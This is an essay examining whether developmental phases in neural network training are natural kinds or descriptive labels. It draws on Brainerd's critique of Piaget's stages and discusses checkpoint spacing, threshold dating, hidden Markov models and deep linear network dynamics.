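# Are developmental phases in neural network training natural kinds or descriptive labels?

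## What a training phase is, and what would make it a natural kind

A training phase is a stretch of a neural network's training that researchers give one name because they think the network stays similar throughout in some important way. Some authors call it a stage, the word embryologists and psychologists use when they describe how embryos and children develop. The change from one phase to the next is a transition, whether sudden or gradual.

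A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Suppose a researcher takes a copy of such a model from early in its training, feeds it several thousand openings like "The keys to the cabinet", and inspects the numbers it computes while processing them. The researcher can already tell from those numbers whether each subject is singular or plural. But when the researcher compares the model's scores for "is" and "are" as the next word, the right verb scores higher only half the time, no better than chance. In copies from later in training, the right verb nearly always scores higher.

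The early copy could be described as being in a phase in which it contains the information but cannot yet use it. On a modest reading, this means only that two measurements disagreed during a certain stretch of training. On a more ambitious reading, something about the network produces both results during that stretch, would show up under other measurements too, would occur in another network after the same training, and ends for a reason. The phase can explain why the model gets its verbs wrong only if the ambitious reading is right. Philosophers would call such a phase a natural kind, which is a grouping that follows divisions in the world and not only the interests of whoever does the grouping.

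### Training, and the instruments for watching it

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of weights, which are random at the start of training. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad those predictions were. For a single token it is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, *p* = 1 gives a loss of zero, *p* = 0.5 a loss of about 0.69, and *p* = 0.01 a loss of about 4.6. In each training step, the training program averages the loss over a batch of text, works out which direction to move each weight to lower that average, and moves the weight slightly that way. A training run repeats this step many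 thousands of times.

Each training step changes the weights only slightly. The network's behavior, or how its parts work together, can still change a great deal over a few steps, just as a glass on a slowly tilting table stays in place for a long time and then slides off.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one training step. Researchers keep only some checkpoints, so they see a run as a series of snapshots. A seed is the number that determines a run's random initial weights and the order of its data. Runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, so comparing them helps show which events result from the training set-up and which from a particular seed.

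For each token, successive layers of the network compute internal states, which are lists of numbers, and pass them on. Attention heads are components that let the computation at one token use the internal states of earlier tokens, so the model can use the plural in "keys" when it predicts a later verb. The readout, or unembedding matrix, turns the last internal state into a score for each possible next token.

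A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from a network's internal states. If an internal state is a vector *h*, a linear probe for singular and plural computes *w·h + b* and predicts "plural" when the result is positive. The researcher fits *w* and *b* on one set of labelled sentences and tests them on another. Information is decodable if a probe recovers it better than suitable controls do, such as the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. A network is competent at a task if its own output is correct without a probe. In this example, that means it scores "are" higher than "is" after a plural subject. Decodability is measured through a probe fitted to one distinction, whereas competence is measured through the network's own readout, which training is still adjusting for every token in the vocabulary.

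### What philosophers require of a natural kind

On the oldest account, the members of a kind share an essence. Chemical elements are the standard example. All gold atoms, and only gold atoms, have 79 protons, and this explains gold's colour, density and resistance to corrosion. A training phase of this sort would need a property that all of its checkpoints share, that no other checkpoint has, and that explains whatever else researchers observe in the phase. A particular range of loss would not qualify, because the loss results from the network's organisation and so cannot explain it.

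That account fits biology badly. No visible trait is essential to being a tiger, since a tiger may be white or lose a leg. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a species is a cluster of properties that keep occurring together because some mechanism holds them together. For tigers, the mechanism includes interbreeding and common descent. By this standard, a phase could tolerate exceptions. Decodable grammatical number, chance-level accuracy on verbs, a certain range of loss and a certain pattern of attention might usually appear and disappear together, and a checkpoint that lacked one of them could still belong to the phase. But something in the network or the training process would also have to keep these properties together.

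The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi describes natural kinds as nodes in causal networks, where certain core properties cause others wherever they occur. In cholera, for example, infection with a particular bacterium leads to a toxin in the gut, which causes fluid loss and then collapse. This causal sequence has to repeat from case to case, but nothing has to hold the symptoms in balance. A training phase would qualify as a natural kind if some property of the network during that phase produced the other properties, or produced the next phase, in run after run.

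Conventionalists think that a classification doesn't have to match a division in nature. The five bright stars of Cassiopeia lie at very different distances from Earth and form a W only when seen from our part of the galaxy, but sailors could still steer by them. A training phase defined by convention would need a purpose and a rule that different people apply in the same way. Two researchers with different purposes could divide the same training run at different points without either being wrong.

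### Brainerd on Piaget's stages

Developmental psychologists had much the same argument about children in the 1970s. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that intelligence grows through a fixed series of stages, usually listed as sensorimotor, preoperational, concrete-operational and formal-operational. The classic sign of concrete-operational thinking is conservation, such as knowing that pouring juice into a taller glass does not make more juice. Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment*, points out that Piaget regarded the stages as both a tool for analysis and natural divisions, and likened them to the classifications of zoology and botany. The usefulness of a stage scheme is therefore not evidence for or against its reality.

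Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, asked what would justify Piaget's claim that his stages are real, and first distinguished three uses of the word "stage". As a metaphor, a stage evokes an image and need not refer to anything measurable. As a description, it is a slice of some behaviour that changes with age. In Piaget's account of number, for example, a child in Stage I cannot match two rows of objects one to one. A child in Stage II can, but no longer thinks the rows match after someone rearranges one of them. A child in Stage III still thinks they match. Such slices can be precise, but the theorist decides where to cut by standards such as economy and elegance, and several schemes may describe the same children equally well.

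For a stage to explain behaviour, it must describe behaviour that changes with age, name the prior causes that produce the change and link the stage's behaviours, and include a way to measure those causes independently of the behaviour. Brainerd treated independent measurement as the deciding test. In his example, a mother asks why her one-year-old son sucks his thumb and is told that he is in the oral stage. Psychoanalysts attributed the stage to psychodynamic processes but could detect those processes only through the sucking and similar habits, so the answer is circular. Brainerd contrasted this with a scheme for salamander embryos in which the stages of movement came with neurological events that an anatomist could observe separately.

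The same risk applies to the verb example. If the only evidence for the phase is that a probe detects grammatical number while the model's verbs are wrong, the phase cannot explain why the verbs are wrong.

Piaget denied that the stages were "subjective cuts arbitrarily made by the research worker" and offered five criteria for their reality. The main one was invariant sequence, meaning that the behaviours of successive stages should appear in the same order in every culture. Brainerd objected that many such orders are measurement sequences, in which a later behaviour consists of an earlier one plus something more. Multiplication, for instance, is repeated addition. In a large group of schoolchildren, some will be able to do neither, some only to add, and some to do both. If a child seemed able to multiply but not to add, the examiner would conclude that one of the tests was faulty. The order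 comes from the tests, so no fact about children could overturn it. We still need a cause to explain why children learn to multiply at all, but not to explain why they learn it after addition.

Two further criteria, integration (each stage absorbs the one before) and consolidation (each stage prepares the next), amounted to predictions about order and failed for the same reason. The criterion of cognitive structure, which requires each stage to have its own abstract pattern of operations, failed for other reasons. The patterns described tasks, or at best behaviour. Brainerd also found that elementary schoolchildren could solve some problems that had the pattern of the adolescent stage.

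That left equilibration, the idea that development settles into successive balances. Brainerd took it to imply that children acquire skills in spurts separated by quieter periods, and accepted that such spurts would be real evidence for stages, since behaviours that emerge abruptly together probably have a common cause. But in the published data, children acquired concrete-operational skills gradually over several years, with some skills appearing before the stage's nominal start and others after its nominal end. Brainerd concluded that Piaget's stages were acceptable as descriptions, but that nobody had shown them to be more than that.

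In a response to critics, Brainerd added a statistical difficulty. Let *P* be the share of children who have a concept, *f* the chance that a child without it answers a test item correctly, and *m* the chance that a child with it answers wrongly. The expected share of correct answers is then

*P* + (1 − *P*)*f* − *Pm*.

Suppose that half the children have concept A and the same half have concept B. Let *f* be the chance that a child without the concept passes its test, and *m* the chance that a child with the concept fails. If the test for A has *f* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.05, 57.5% of the children will pass it. If the test for B has *f* = 0 and *m* = 0.3, 35% will pass. A would seem to develop earlier, although neither came first. Probes and verb choices are also tests with error rates, so a gap between their scores may not mean that what they measure developed at different times.

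### Replies to Brainerd

The journal printed 27 commentaries alongside the article. Several commentators agreed that Piaget's theory was in trouble but rejected Brainerd's reasons.

Critics objected most to the demand for independent measurement. Robert Ennis observed that physicists and biologists explained things by atoms and genes before they had any separate way to measure either. He also argued that everyday explanations can be informative without independent evidence. Saying that your boss snapped at you because she is in a grumpy mood rules out chance and a mistake of yours, even if other snapping is the only evidence for the mood. Brainerd answered that atoms and genes lie at a deeper level than the facts they explain, and that the scientists who proposed them expected someone to measure them eventually, whereas stages are "behaviors with the fine detail erased". The demand is easier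 to meet for neural networks than it was for children, because researchers can read every weight, but they still have to decide which measurement of the weights or internal states represents the cause.

John Flavell thought that Brainerd had failed to distinguish the causes of a stage from the behavior it explains. A stage might account for a child's answers on many tasks even if nobody knew how the child had reached it. Similarly, a phase could explain a model's errors on a new test before anyone understood why training led to that phase. This seems right, and it softens Brainerd's requirement, but the explanation is still circular unless the phase predicts something beyond the observations that defined it.

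On measurement sequences, Thomas Berndt noted that children who memorised their times tables might multiply before they could add. Joseph Scandura showed that a child could also multiply just by counting. To find 3 × 2, the child lays out a grid of three columns and two rows and counts the cells. He concluded that one process can contain another, but that tasks themselves have no logical order, because there is always more than one way to solve a task. Anyone who calls an order inevitable is making an assumption about how the learner solves the tasks.

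Ellen Markman added that people easily mistake familiar facts for logical truths. She also identified an error in the other direction, in which researchers turn a testable claim into a definition. Piaget had proposed that children cannot conserve quantity until they can compensate for a glass's width and height together. When some children passed a conservation test but then failed a compensation test, he classed their success as "pseudoconservation", which made his claim true by definition. The claim that competence requires decodable information could also become untestable if researchers refused to count a correct output as real competence until a probe could decode the information.

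Two other commentators, Albert Yonas and Lawrence Carleton, argued that even if logic fixed the order on each task, a child's progress on many different tasks at the same age would be convincing evidence of a common underlying process. Kurt Fischer warned, however, that any two things that grow with age will correlate. In a sample of two- to seven-year-olds, his group found a correlation of 0.88 between classification skill and shoe size. Nearly everything about a network changes with the number of training steps, so a correlation between two curves over a run is weak evidence of a shared phase unless the changes coincide closely in time.

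The most sceptical comments concerned the observer. Lewis Lipsitt warned against reification, treating a label or summary statistic as if it were a thing with its own causes and effects. An experimenter who sets the pass mark at 50% correct instead of 80% creates more "learners" without any change in the pupils. For Lipsitt, "stages represent gaps in our information as scientists", and they should shrink as knowledge of the process improves. David Klahr, drawing on the computer scientist Allen Newell, argued that whether a change looks abrupt depends on the time scale of the observations and the size of the unit under study. John and Janice Baldwin used a continuous variable to explain an apparent set of stages in infant monkeys, which pass from clinging to their mothers, to exploring, to social play. The variable is the level of stimulation that the infant finds rewarding, which rises as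 the world becomes familiar.

Four years later, the journal returned to the question in *Continuing commentary*, where Perret-Clermont (1982) urged psychologists to study the processes that produce stages. In experiments by Perret-Clermont and colleagues, children reorganised their thinking mainly when they had to settle a disagreement with a partner on the same task. This evidence differs from an age chart because the experimenters changed a supposed cause and observed the effect on development. Brainerd replied that the commentary had not addressed the circularity. In particular, being able to describe a task in the language of algebra is no reason to think that the algebra is in the child's head. Researchers who find an elegant description of what a network computes should be equally cautious about concluding that the network itself uses that description.

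### Four tests for a training phase

This exchange suggests four tests for phases in training. One is abruptness, meaning that the network changes faster at a transition than before or after it. Brainerd still hoped this test would work for children, since slow growth over years could hide the sudden acquisition of single concepts. Sue Taylor Parker noted that averages over many children hide the pace of each one. Brainerd therefore proposed a model in which a child's chance of a correct answer jumps between only three values (zero, some constant *p*, and one). The researcher fits the model to trial-by-trial records and checks whether it predicts measures such as the total number of errors and the trial of the last error. In networks, averaging over runs can hide a jump, while sparse checkpoints or a strict pass mark can make gradual change look like one.

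An observed order, such as decodability before competence, is evidence about how networks develop only if valid measurements could have shown the reverse. Researchers can test this by describing, before they measure, a possible result that would reverse the order and that nobody would dismiss as a faulty measurement.

Recurrence means that the same phases appear under other seeds, and agreement means that different kinds of measurement show a boundary at the same training steps. The two belong in one test because a boundary that appears in only one run or one measure may be an accident of that run or measure.

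The remaining test is intervention, in which researchers change the supposed cause, perhaps by altering the training data or disabling a component, and see whether the phase shifts or vanishes and whether its other properties shift or vanish along with it. This test comes closest to what Brainerd wanted from an explanatory stage, because researchers must be able to identify a cause separately from its effects in order to manipulate it.

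How much each test matters depends on the account of natural kinds. An essentialist should care a good deal about abruptness, because a checkpoint either has the essential property or lacks it. For Boyd, recurrence and agreement matter most, along with evidence of the mechanism behind them. For Khalidi, intervention matters most. Conventionalists can accept a phase that fails every test if people can apply the label consistently and find it useful. The test of order mainly guards against false support on any of these accounts.

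A phase can have gradual transitions and still be a natural kind, since natural kinds need not have sharp edges. One species can turn into another over many generations with no identifiable first member, and biologists still count both as real groupings. Winstanley similarly proposes a fuzzy notion of Piaget's stages that allows for variation in when children master particular tasks. Children typically grasp the conservation of matter before that of weight, and weight before volume, although in Piaget's theory one cognitive structure serves for all three. A sharp stage boundary would have to fall partway through that series. When a phase has no sharp boundary, the other tests matter more, because agreement between measures and a joint response to intervention are then needed to distinguish the phase from an arbitrary division of a smooth curve.

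## How checkpoints are turned into phases

To divide a training run into phases, researchers decide which checkpoints to save, what to measure in them, how to scale time, how to smooth the resulting curve, and which rule to use to place boundaries. Each decision can move a boundary, and some can create one in data that change smoothly.

### Which checkpoints exist

Many studies of training use Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released with their training data. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe saving each model at step 0, at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. This gives 154 checkpoints per model. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

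From step 1 to step 2,000, each checkpoint comes at about twice the step number of the one before, so the timing of an early event is uncertain by a factor of two. By step 100,000, the uncertainty is 1%. But the early checkpoints are fewer steps apart, so a change that takes 300 steps would span several checkpoints if it started at step 20 but would fall between two neighbouring ones if it started at step 20,100. Later in training, a gradual change over 900 steps can look exactly like a jump.

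This limit affects a recent claim about Pythia-1.4B. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) used two geometric summaries to describe how the model's internal states were arranged at 19 checkpoints. They measured the share of the later layers' states that fell in a region typical of other trained models. This share rose from almost zero at step 256 to a large majority at step 512, which they interpret as a phase transition. As they note, no checkpoint exists between those steps, so the change could have taken anywhere from one step to all 256.

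Leaving out early checkpoints can also hide patterns that grow and fade early in training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, broke Pythia-1B's readout weights into recurring patterns and sorted them by when they grew and faded. With checkpoints from the whole run, 24% of the patterns peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers fitted the patterns only to the same model's checkpoints from step 256 onward, 0.02% did.

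### Measurement, time and smoothing

A phase also depends on what researchers measure. Biderman and colleagues report a "phase change" after step 65,000, when accuracy in their models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occur in the training data. A phase change defined this way need not coincide with a change in the loss or the internal states.

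The scale of the time axis can change a curve's apparent shape completely. Suppose that a model's accuracy at step *t* is

*A*(*t*) = *t*/(*t* + 3000).

If *x* is the natural logarithm of *t*, the same formula becomes 1/(1 + e^−(*x* − ln 3000)), the standard S-shaped logistic curve, centred on step 3,000. A plot with logarithmic time therefore shows a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau, with accuracy passing 10% at step 333 and 90% at step 27,000. On a linear time axis, the slope is 3000/(*t* + 3000)², which is greatest at step 0 and falls from then on, so the curve has no S-shape or slow start. Plotting the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)), against logarithmic time gives a straight line.

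Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, identify three phases in how Pythia models learn word forms, such as the plural "books" after "I love": initialization, accelerated learning and maturity plateau. They separate the phases at two turning points on a logarithmic axis. The first comes before 100 million tokens (about step 48), and the second between 1 and 10 billion tokens. On a linear axis, the first phase would take up about 0.03% of the run. The phases may be real, but the shape of the curve is weak evidence for them, because any measure that rises smoothly from a floor to a ceiling over several powers of ten will seem to have the same three parts on a logarithmic axis.

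Logarithmic time makes early events visible and linear time matches the number of updates, but neither is the correct axis. Updates are not equal units, because the learning rate, which sets how far each one moves the weights, changes during training. In Pythia it rises until step 1,430, which is between two saved checkpoints. Changing the time scale moves the point where a curve looks steepest, but it cannot change which of two curves crosses a given level first or turn a gradual change into a true jump.

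Researchers who look for the largest change between neighbouring checkpoints have a related problem, because the checkpoint spacing sets the interval over which they measure change. For the same learning curve, the largest rise in *A*(*t*) comes between steps 0 and 1,000 with checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, between steps 1,000 and 2,000 on the full Pythia grid, and between steps 2,000 and 4,000 if the step numbers keep doubling after 1,000.

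Smoothing reduces noise but adds assumptions. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) notes that averaging training records over longer windows makes estimates steadier but delays the detection of changes. Fitting a curve to the whole run avoids that delay, but the type of curve limits what researchers can find. A sigmoid has one rise, so it suggests one transition. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) rejected a single sigmoid for word-learning curves because many of them level off partway, near the value a model would reach by knowing only how common each word is. A double sigmoid fitted better, but it splits the acquisition of a word into two transitions.

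### Dating by threshold

The simplest rule dates a transition to the training step at which a curve crosses some level. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) adapted this rule from child language research, where a word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of children say it. Chang and Bergen trained four language models for a million steps each and tracked 611 words from a standard checklist of early vocabulary.

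For each word, they collected up to 512 occurrences in text held out from training. At each of 208 checkpoints, they computed the model's average surprisal, −log₂ *p*, which is the loss on that word in bits. They fitted a sigmoid to the resulting curve and set the cutoff halfway between the surprisal of random guessing and the lowest surprisal the model ever reached for the word. The word's date was the step, on a logarithmic scale, at which the sigmoid crossed this cutoff.

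For the word "for" in one of the models, random guessing gives a surprisal of 14.9 bits and the model's best value was 4.4, so the halfway cutoff is 9.65. That corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 800, compared with about 1 in 21 at the model's best. The model therefore counts as having acquired the word while still giving it very little probability. If a longer run lowered the best surprisal, the cutoff would fall and the acquisition date would move later, even though the early checkpoints had not changed. The resemblance to the 50% cutoff in child research is loose, because that cutoff is a share of children rather than a position on one learner's curve.

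Chang and Bergen considered using the midpoint of the fitted sigmoid instead. For the word "for", the best-fitting sigmoid had an upper limit of more than 156,000 bits, because the data covered only a small part of the curve. Its midpoint fell at 10^−9.6 steps, long before the first update. They also tried cutoffs at every 10%. The dates changed, but nearly all their conclusions about what makes a model learn a word early or late kept the same direction, including that frequent words come first. Threshold dates can therefore support comparisons between words without showing that anything special happens in the network at the threshold.

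In the worked example, thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% date the acquisition of one skill to steps 1,000, 3,000 and 9,000. The choice of threshold can also change the order of two skills if their curves differ in steepness. It would never do so if every skill followed a curve of the form used in the example, with its own number in place of 3,000. But suppose accuracy on a second skill is *t*²/(*t*² + 2500²). The second skill reaches 25% after the first, at about step 1,440, but reaches 50% before it, at step 2,500. A claim that one skill precedes another should therefore hold over a range of thresholds. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) reports dates at the 50% threshold and also averages them over thresholds from 50% to 95%, but an average can still hide a reversal in order.

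Noisy curves can cross a threshold more than once. One remedy is to require the score to stay above the threshold, as He and colleagues do when they count a word category as decodable only after three successive checkpoints. Another is to use the first crossing, whatever happens later. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) does this for networks that show grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. Some of these networks fall back below 95% accuracy long after the change, so a rule based only on current accuracy would put those late checkpoints in the phase before the change.

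### Hidden Markov models

Other methods search a whole run for the best way to divide it into phases. A change-point algorithm, for instance, looks for places where a series shifts from one typical level to another. *The Ignition Index* (2026) ran one on 19 Pythia-410M checkpoints, using a statistic that summarises probe accuracy across layers, and found a boundary at step 256. The statistic averaged 39.6 before the boundary and 66.0 after it. The algorithm required every segment to contain at least three checkpoints. Three of these checkpoints can span steps 0 to 2 or steps 32,000 to 143,000, so the minimum length of a phase was far longer late in the run than at the start.

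In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a hidden Markov model, which treats a series of measurements as the output of a system that is always in one of a few unobserved states. They trained 40 runs for most of their tasks to see how runs with different seeds diverge.

A network has too many weights to fit such a model to them directly, so the researchers reduced each checkpoint to 14 statistics. Six are the average L1 norm of the weight matrices (the sum of absolute values), their average L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), the ratio of these norms, and the mean, median and variance of the weights. Three more are the mean, median and variance of the biases, which are constants added within layers. The other five describe how the weight matrices transform vectors, including the most that a layer can stretch a vector. For each run, the researchers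 rescaled every statistic to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This makes the statistics comparable, but it also stretches a small drift to the same size as a large one.

The model has two parts. The first is a table of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state between one checkpoint and the next, which depend only on the current state. The second is a normal distribution for each state *k*, centered on a typical set of statistics *μₖ*, with Σₖ describing the variation around it. Nobody knows the states in advance, so the Baum–Welch algorithm starts from a guess at the table and distributions. It works out how probable each state is at each checkpoint, re-estimates the table and distributions from those probabilities, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Each checkpoint can then be labeled with a state.

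The fitted model can depend on the initial guess. *Multidimensional latent Markov models in a developmental study of inhibitory control* (2009) applied related models to young children's test results and found that most of the fitted models had several peaks in the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model. A fitting procedure can stop at any of these peaks, so researchers need to try many starting points.

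To choose the number of states, Hu and colleagues set aside 20% of the runs and took the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC) on them. The formula is

BIC = *q* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*,

where *q* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *n* the number of observations and *L* the likelihood. More states raise the likelihood but also the penalty. The rule gave between three and six states, depending on the task.

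That number is the best only among models with discrete states, because the comparison included no other kind. Hu and colleagues chose a discrete model because earlier studies had described learning as passing through a few distinct states. The rule could in principle select a single state, but steady growth will usually prevent that. If a statistic rises in a straight line over 100 checkpoints, then after rescaling, one state has to cover the whole line with a standard deviation of 1. Five states can each cover a fifth of it with a standard deviation of 0.2, which raises ln *L* by ln 5, or about 1.6, per checkpoint and by about 160 in total. The four changes of state and 32 extra adjustable values offset about 90 of that gain. BIC therefore favours five states over one, even though the line has no phases.

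Something similar seems to have happened with real networks. Hu and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, and found that learning was smooth and hardly varied with the seed. Their hidden Markov model still returned five states, which every run visited in the same order. The L1 and L2 norms rose at every transition, so these states look like slices of steady growth. The number of states also depended on the inputs and the method. Hu and colleagues got ten when they used only the L2 norm, and 16, the most they allowed, when they replaced the hidden Markov model with a clustering method that ignores time.

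The paths between states can be more informative than the states, because the method does not force runs onto different paths. In modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113), the runs took different paths. Two of the 40 went directly from the initial state to the one with low loss, and reached 90% accuracy on new examples after an average of 1,810 passes through the training data. The 34 that first entered a second state averaged 2,950 passes, and the four that entered a third state averaged 5,450. Time spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in when runs reached 90% accuracy. Part of that fit is unsurprising, since a run that succeeds late spends more of its checkpoints in whatever states come before success. But the fork itself reflects a difference between runs. When the researchers added a normalisation layer and trained on smaller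 batches, the fork disappeared, leaving three states in a single sequence.

### Checking a boundary

Researchers can check a suspicious jump by saving more checkpoints around it. Suppose *A*(*t*) rises by 15 percentage points between steps 1,000 and 2,000. If the rise is gradual, a new checkpoint at step 1,500 would split it into rises of about 8 and 7 points, and further checkpoints would divide it again. If it is a true jump, the full rise would still fall between two neighboring checkpoints as the gap between them narrows. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* shows how to obtain extra checkpoints after a run has ended, by repeating the training from the same seed, saving the model at chosen steps and checking that it matches the original. This can take little compute for early boundaries, since repeating a Pythia run up to step 512 would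 take less than 0.4% of the original steps, but exact repetition also requires closely matched software and hardware.

A boundary should also stand out from those found in null data, which resemble the real data but lack the feature in question. The researcher runs the entire procedure, including the search for the best boundary, on many null series and counts how often the result is at least as strong as the real one. If this happens in *b* out of *B* series, the usual estimate of the *p*-value is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). Repeating the search matters because the best of many possible boundaries will often look strong by chance.

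The right null model depends on the claim. To test whether a method finds phases where there are none, researchers can generate smooth curves, add realistic noise and sample them at the same checkpoints. Shuffling the real checkpoints would be too easy a test, since almost any curve with a trend would pass it. To test whether several measures change together, researchers can shift each one along the time axis by a different amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning, as He and colleagues do for changes in the readout. This preserves each measure's pattern but removes the alignment between measures. If the real measures align more closely than the shifted ones, that is evidence that their changes coincide, but not that they share a cause inside the network, because a wide gap between two checkpoints or a change in the learning rate can also make many measures move at once.

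Change-point methods can also be tested on runs where researchers already know whether a change occurred. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) applied three standard methods to networks whose internal states became less informative partway through training. Even the best combinations of method and measure, chosen after seeing the results, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) in only 9 of the 26 declines, and they also raised alarms in some runs with no decline. A detected change point is therefore weak evidence of a real change until researchers know how often the same method raises false alarms.

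Models with discrete phases also need to be compared with continuous ones. A researcher could fit a smooth curve and a set of discrete states to some runs, then see which better predicts measurements from runs left out of the fitting. A smooth curve with one adjustable number fits *A*(*t*) perfectly, while three flat levels with two boundaries fit worse despite having five adjustable numbers. For the 14 weight statistics, a natural alternative would be a model whose hidden state drifts instead of switching. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes discrete states, and suggest trying a version that allows both switching and continuous change. The same comparison would help evaluate boundaries drawn by other means, such as at the ends of plateaus in the local learning coefficient, a measure of how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss.

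Finally, researchers need enough seeds. The fast route in modular addition appeared in two of 40 runs. At that rate, researchers using five seeds would miss it about three times in four. Large language models are expensive to train repeatedly, but *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty pre-training runs. Averaging runs can hide jumps, so researchers should apply the boundary rule to each run before averaging.

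## The view that phases are real configurations of the learning system

On this view, a phase is the time a network spends near one arrangement of weights. For some simple networks, the equations of training imply that the network will stay close to one arrangement for a long time and then move fairly quickly to another. Researchers can therefore derive these phases from the equations instead of reading them off a training curve, where the boundaries may depend on the checkpoints, the time axis or the smoothing. The arrangement explains what the network can and cannot do during the phase, and the equations explain why the network stays there and why it leaves. Theorists have proved much of this account for very simple networks and have good experimental support for it in slightly richer ones, but it is still an inference for language models.

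### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then by another, with no other operation in between. The product of two matrices is itself a matrix, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it does change how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived formulas for the whole course of training in such networks.

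The same researchers later applied the formulas to a miniature version of what children learn about living things. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), a network receives an item's name (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and must output its properties, such as being able to move or having petals. The relationships between items and properties break down into modes, each linking a group of items to a group of properties. One mode separates animals from plants, another birds from fish, and another trees from flowers. Each mode has a strength *s* that can be calculated from the training data before training begins. Broader distinctions affect more of the data, so their modes are stronger.

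If the inputs are uncorrelated, the initial weights are small and the modes do not interfere with each other, two weights govern the learning of each mode. One weight, *v*, carries the mode into the middle of the network and the other, *w*, carries it out. Their product *a* = *vw* measures how much of the mode the network has learned, and learning is complete when *a* = *s*. Gradient descent changes the weights according to

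*τ* d*v*/d*t* = *w*(*s* − *a*) and *τ* d*w*/d*t* = *v*(*s* − *a*),

where *τ* sets the time scale. If *v* and *w* start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

*τ* d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*).

The right-hand side is close to zero when *a* is close to zero and again when *a* is close to *s*, so *a* follows an S-shaped curve. It reaches half of *s* at

*t* = (*τ*/2*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1),

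where *a*₀ is its starting value.

If *τ* = 1, *a*₀ = 0.001, and the data contain one mode of strength 4 and one of strength 1, the network has learned half of the strong mode at about *t* = 1.04 and half of the weak one at about *t* = 3.45. The strong mode is 90% complete by *t* = 1.31, while the weak mode does not reach 10% until *t* = 2.35. The total squared error starts at about 17 and drops to 0.97 by *t* = 1.5. It is still 0.90 at *t* = 2, then falls below 0.01 by *t* = 5. The error curve alone would suggest two steps with a plateau between them, and in this case the network does learn the two modes in separate steps.

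A single-layer network shows no such steps. Each mode depends on one weight, which approaches *s* at a rate proportional to the remaining distance. With negligible starting weights, every mode is half learned at *t* = 0.69, whatever its strength. The steps come from having two weights, *w* and *v*, that multiply each other. While either weight is tiny, changing the other hardly affects the output, so the other's gradient is small. For the mode of strength 1, the gradient on each weight is about 0.03 at the start and 0.35 at the halfway point, 11 times as large, and it changes continuously between the two.

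The steps also depend on the data. If the data contain 31 modes with strengths evenly spaced from 4 down to 1, the strongest mode takes 0.55 units of time to rise from 10% to 90%, but the halfway points of the two strongest modes are only 0.02 units apart. Even among the weakest modes, where the halfway points are about 0.27 units apart, each rise takes about two units. Many rises overlap at any moment, so the error falls along a smooth curve. Each mode still follows an S-shaped path, but the network as a whole no longer has usefully distinguishable phases.

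Whether modes are learned one after another also depends on the size of the initial weights. With *a*₀ = 0.001, a mode has to be about 2.1 times as strong as the mode of strength 1 to be 90% complete before the weaker one reaches 10%. With *a*₀ = 0.000001, a ratio of 1.4 is enough. Smaller initial weights lengthen the wait before each rise but leave the length of the rise almost unchanged. Saxe and colleagues point out that the rise can therefore be made as short as one likes relative to the wait.

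These results largely meet Brainerd's demand that the cause of a stage be measurable separately from the behaviour it explains. The strengths of the modes depend only on the data, and they determine the order and timing of the phases. They also predict mistakes, so the phases explain something that nobody used to define them. After the network has separated animals from plants but before it has separated birds from fish, it predicts that every animal has some ability to fly. Its prediction that salmon can fly therefore strengthens early in training, and the network later unlearns it. Saxe and colleagues proved that single-layer networks never make such temporary errors.

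Real networks are not linear. Saxe and colleagues (2013) compared their formulas with a simulated network that had a nonlinear function, tanh, in its middle layer. On a task with 32 inputs arranged in a family tree, the formulas approximated the network's learning curves reasonably well, but they warned that the match probably depends on the problem. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare deep linear networks to the hydrogen atom in physics, because theorists can solve both exactly and gain intuition about cases they cannot solve.

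### From one saddle to the next

The loss plateaus between the two steps because training passes close to a saddle point. If the loss is pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights, a saddle point is a position where the ground is level but falls away in some directions, like the top of a mountain pass. In the example with two modes, one saddle lies where all the weights are zero, and another lies where the network has learned the strong mode completely and the weak mode not at all. Training starts near the first saddle, moves close to the second, slows down there because the slope is slight, and finally descends to the minimum.

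During the plateau, the network has a certain level of error, confuses certain items with each other, and has a certain pattern of internal states. All of these follow from its being near one saddle, and the slight slope keeps them together, as Boyd's account of natural kinds requires. The plateau ends because the weak mode, which has been growing exponentially all along, becomes large enough to matter.

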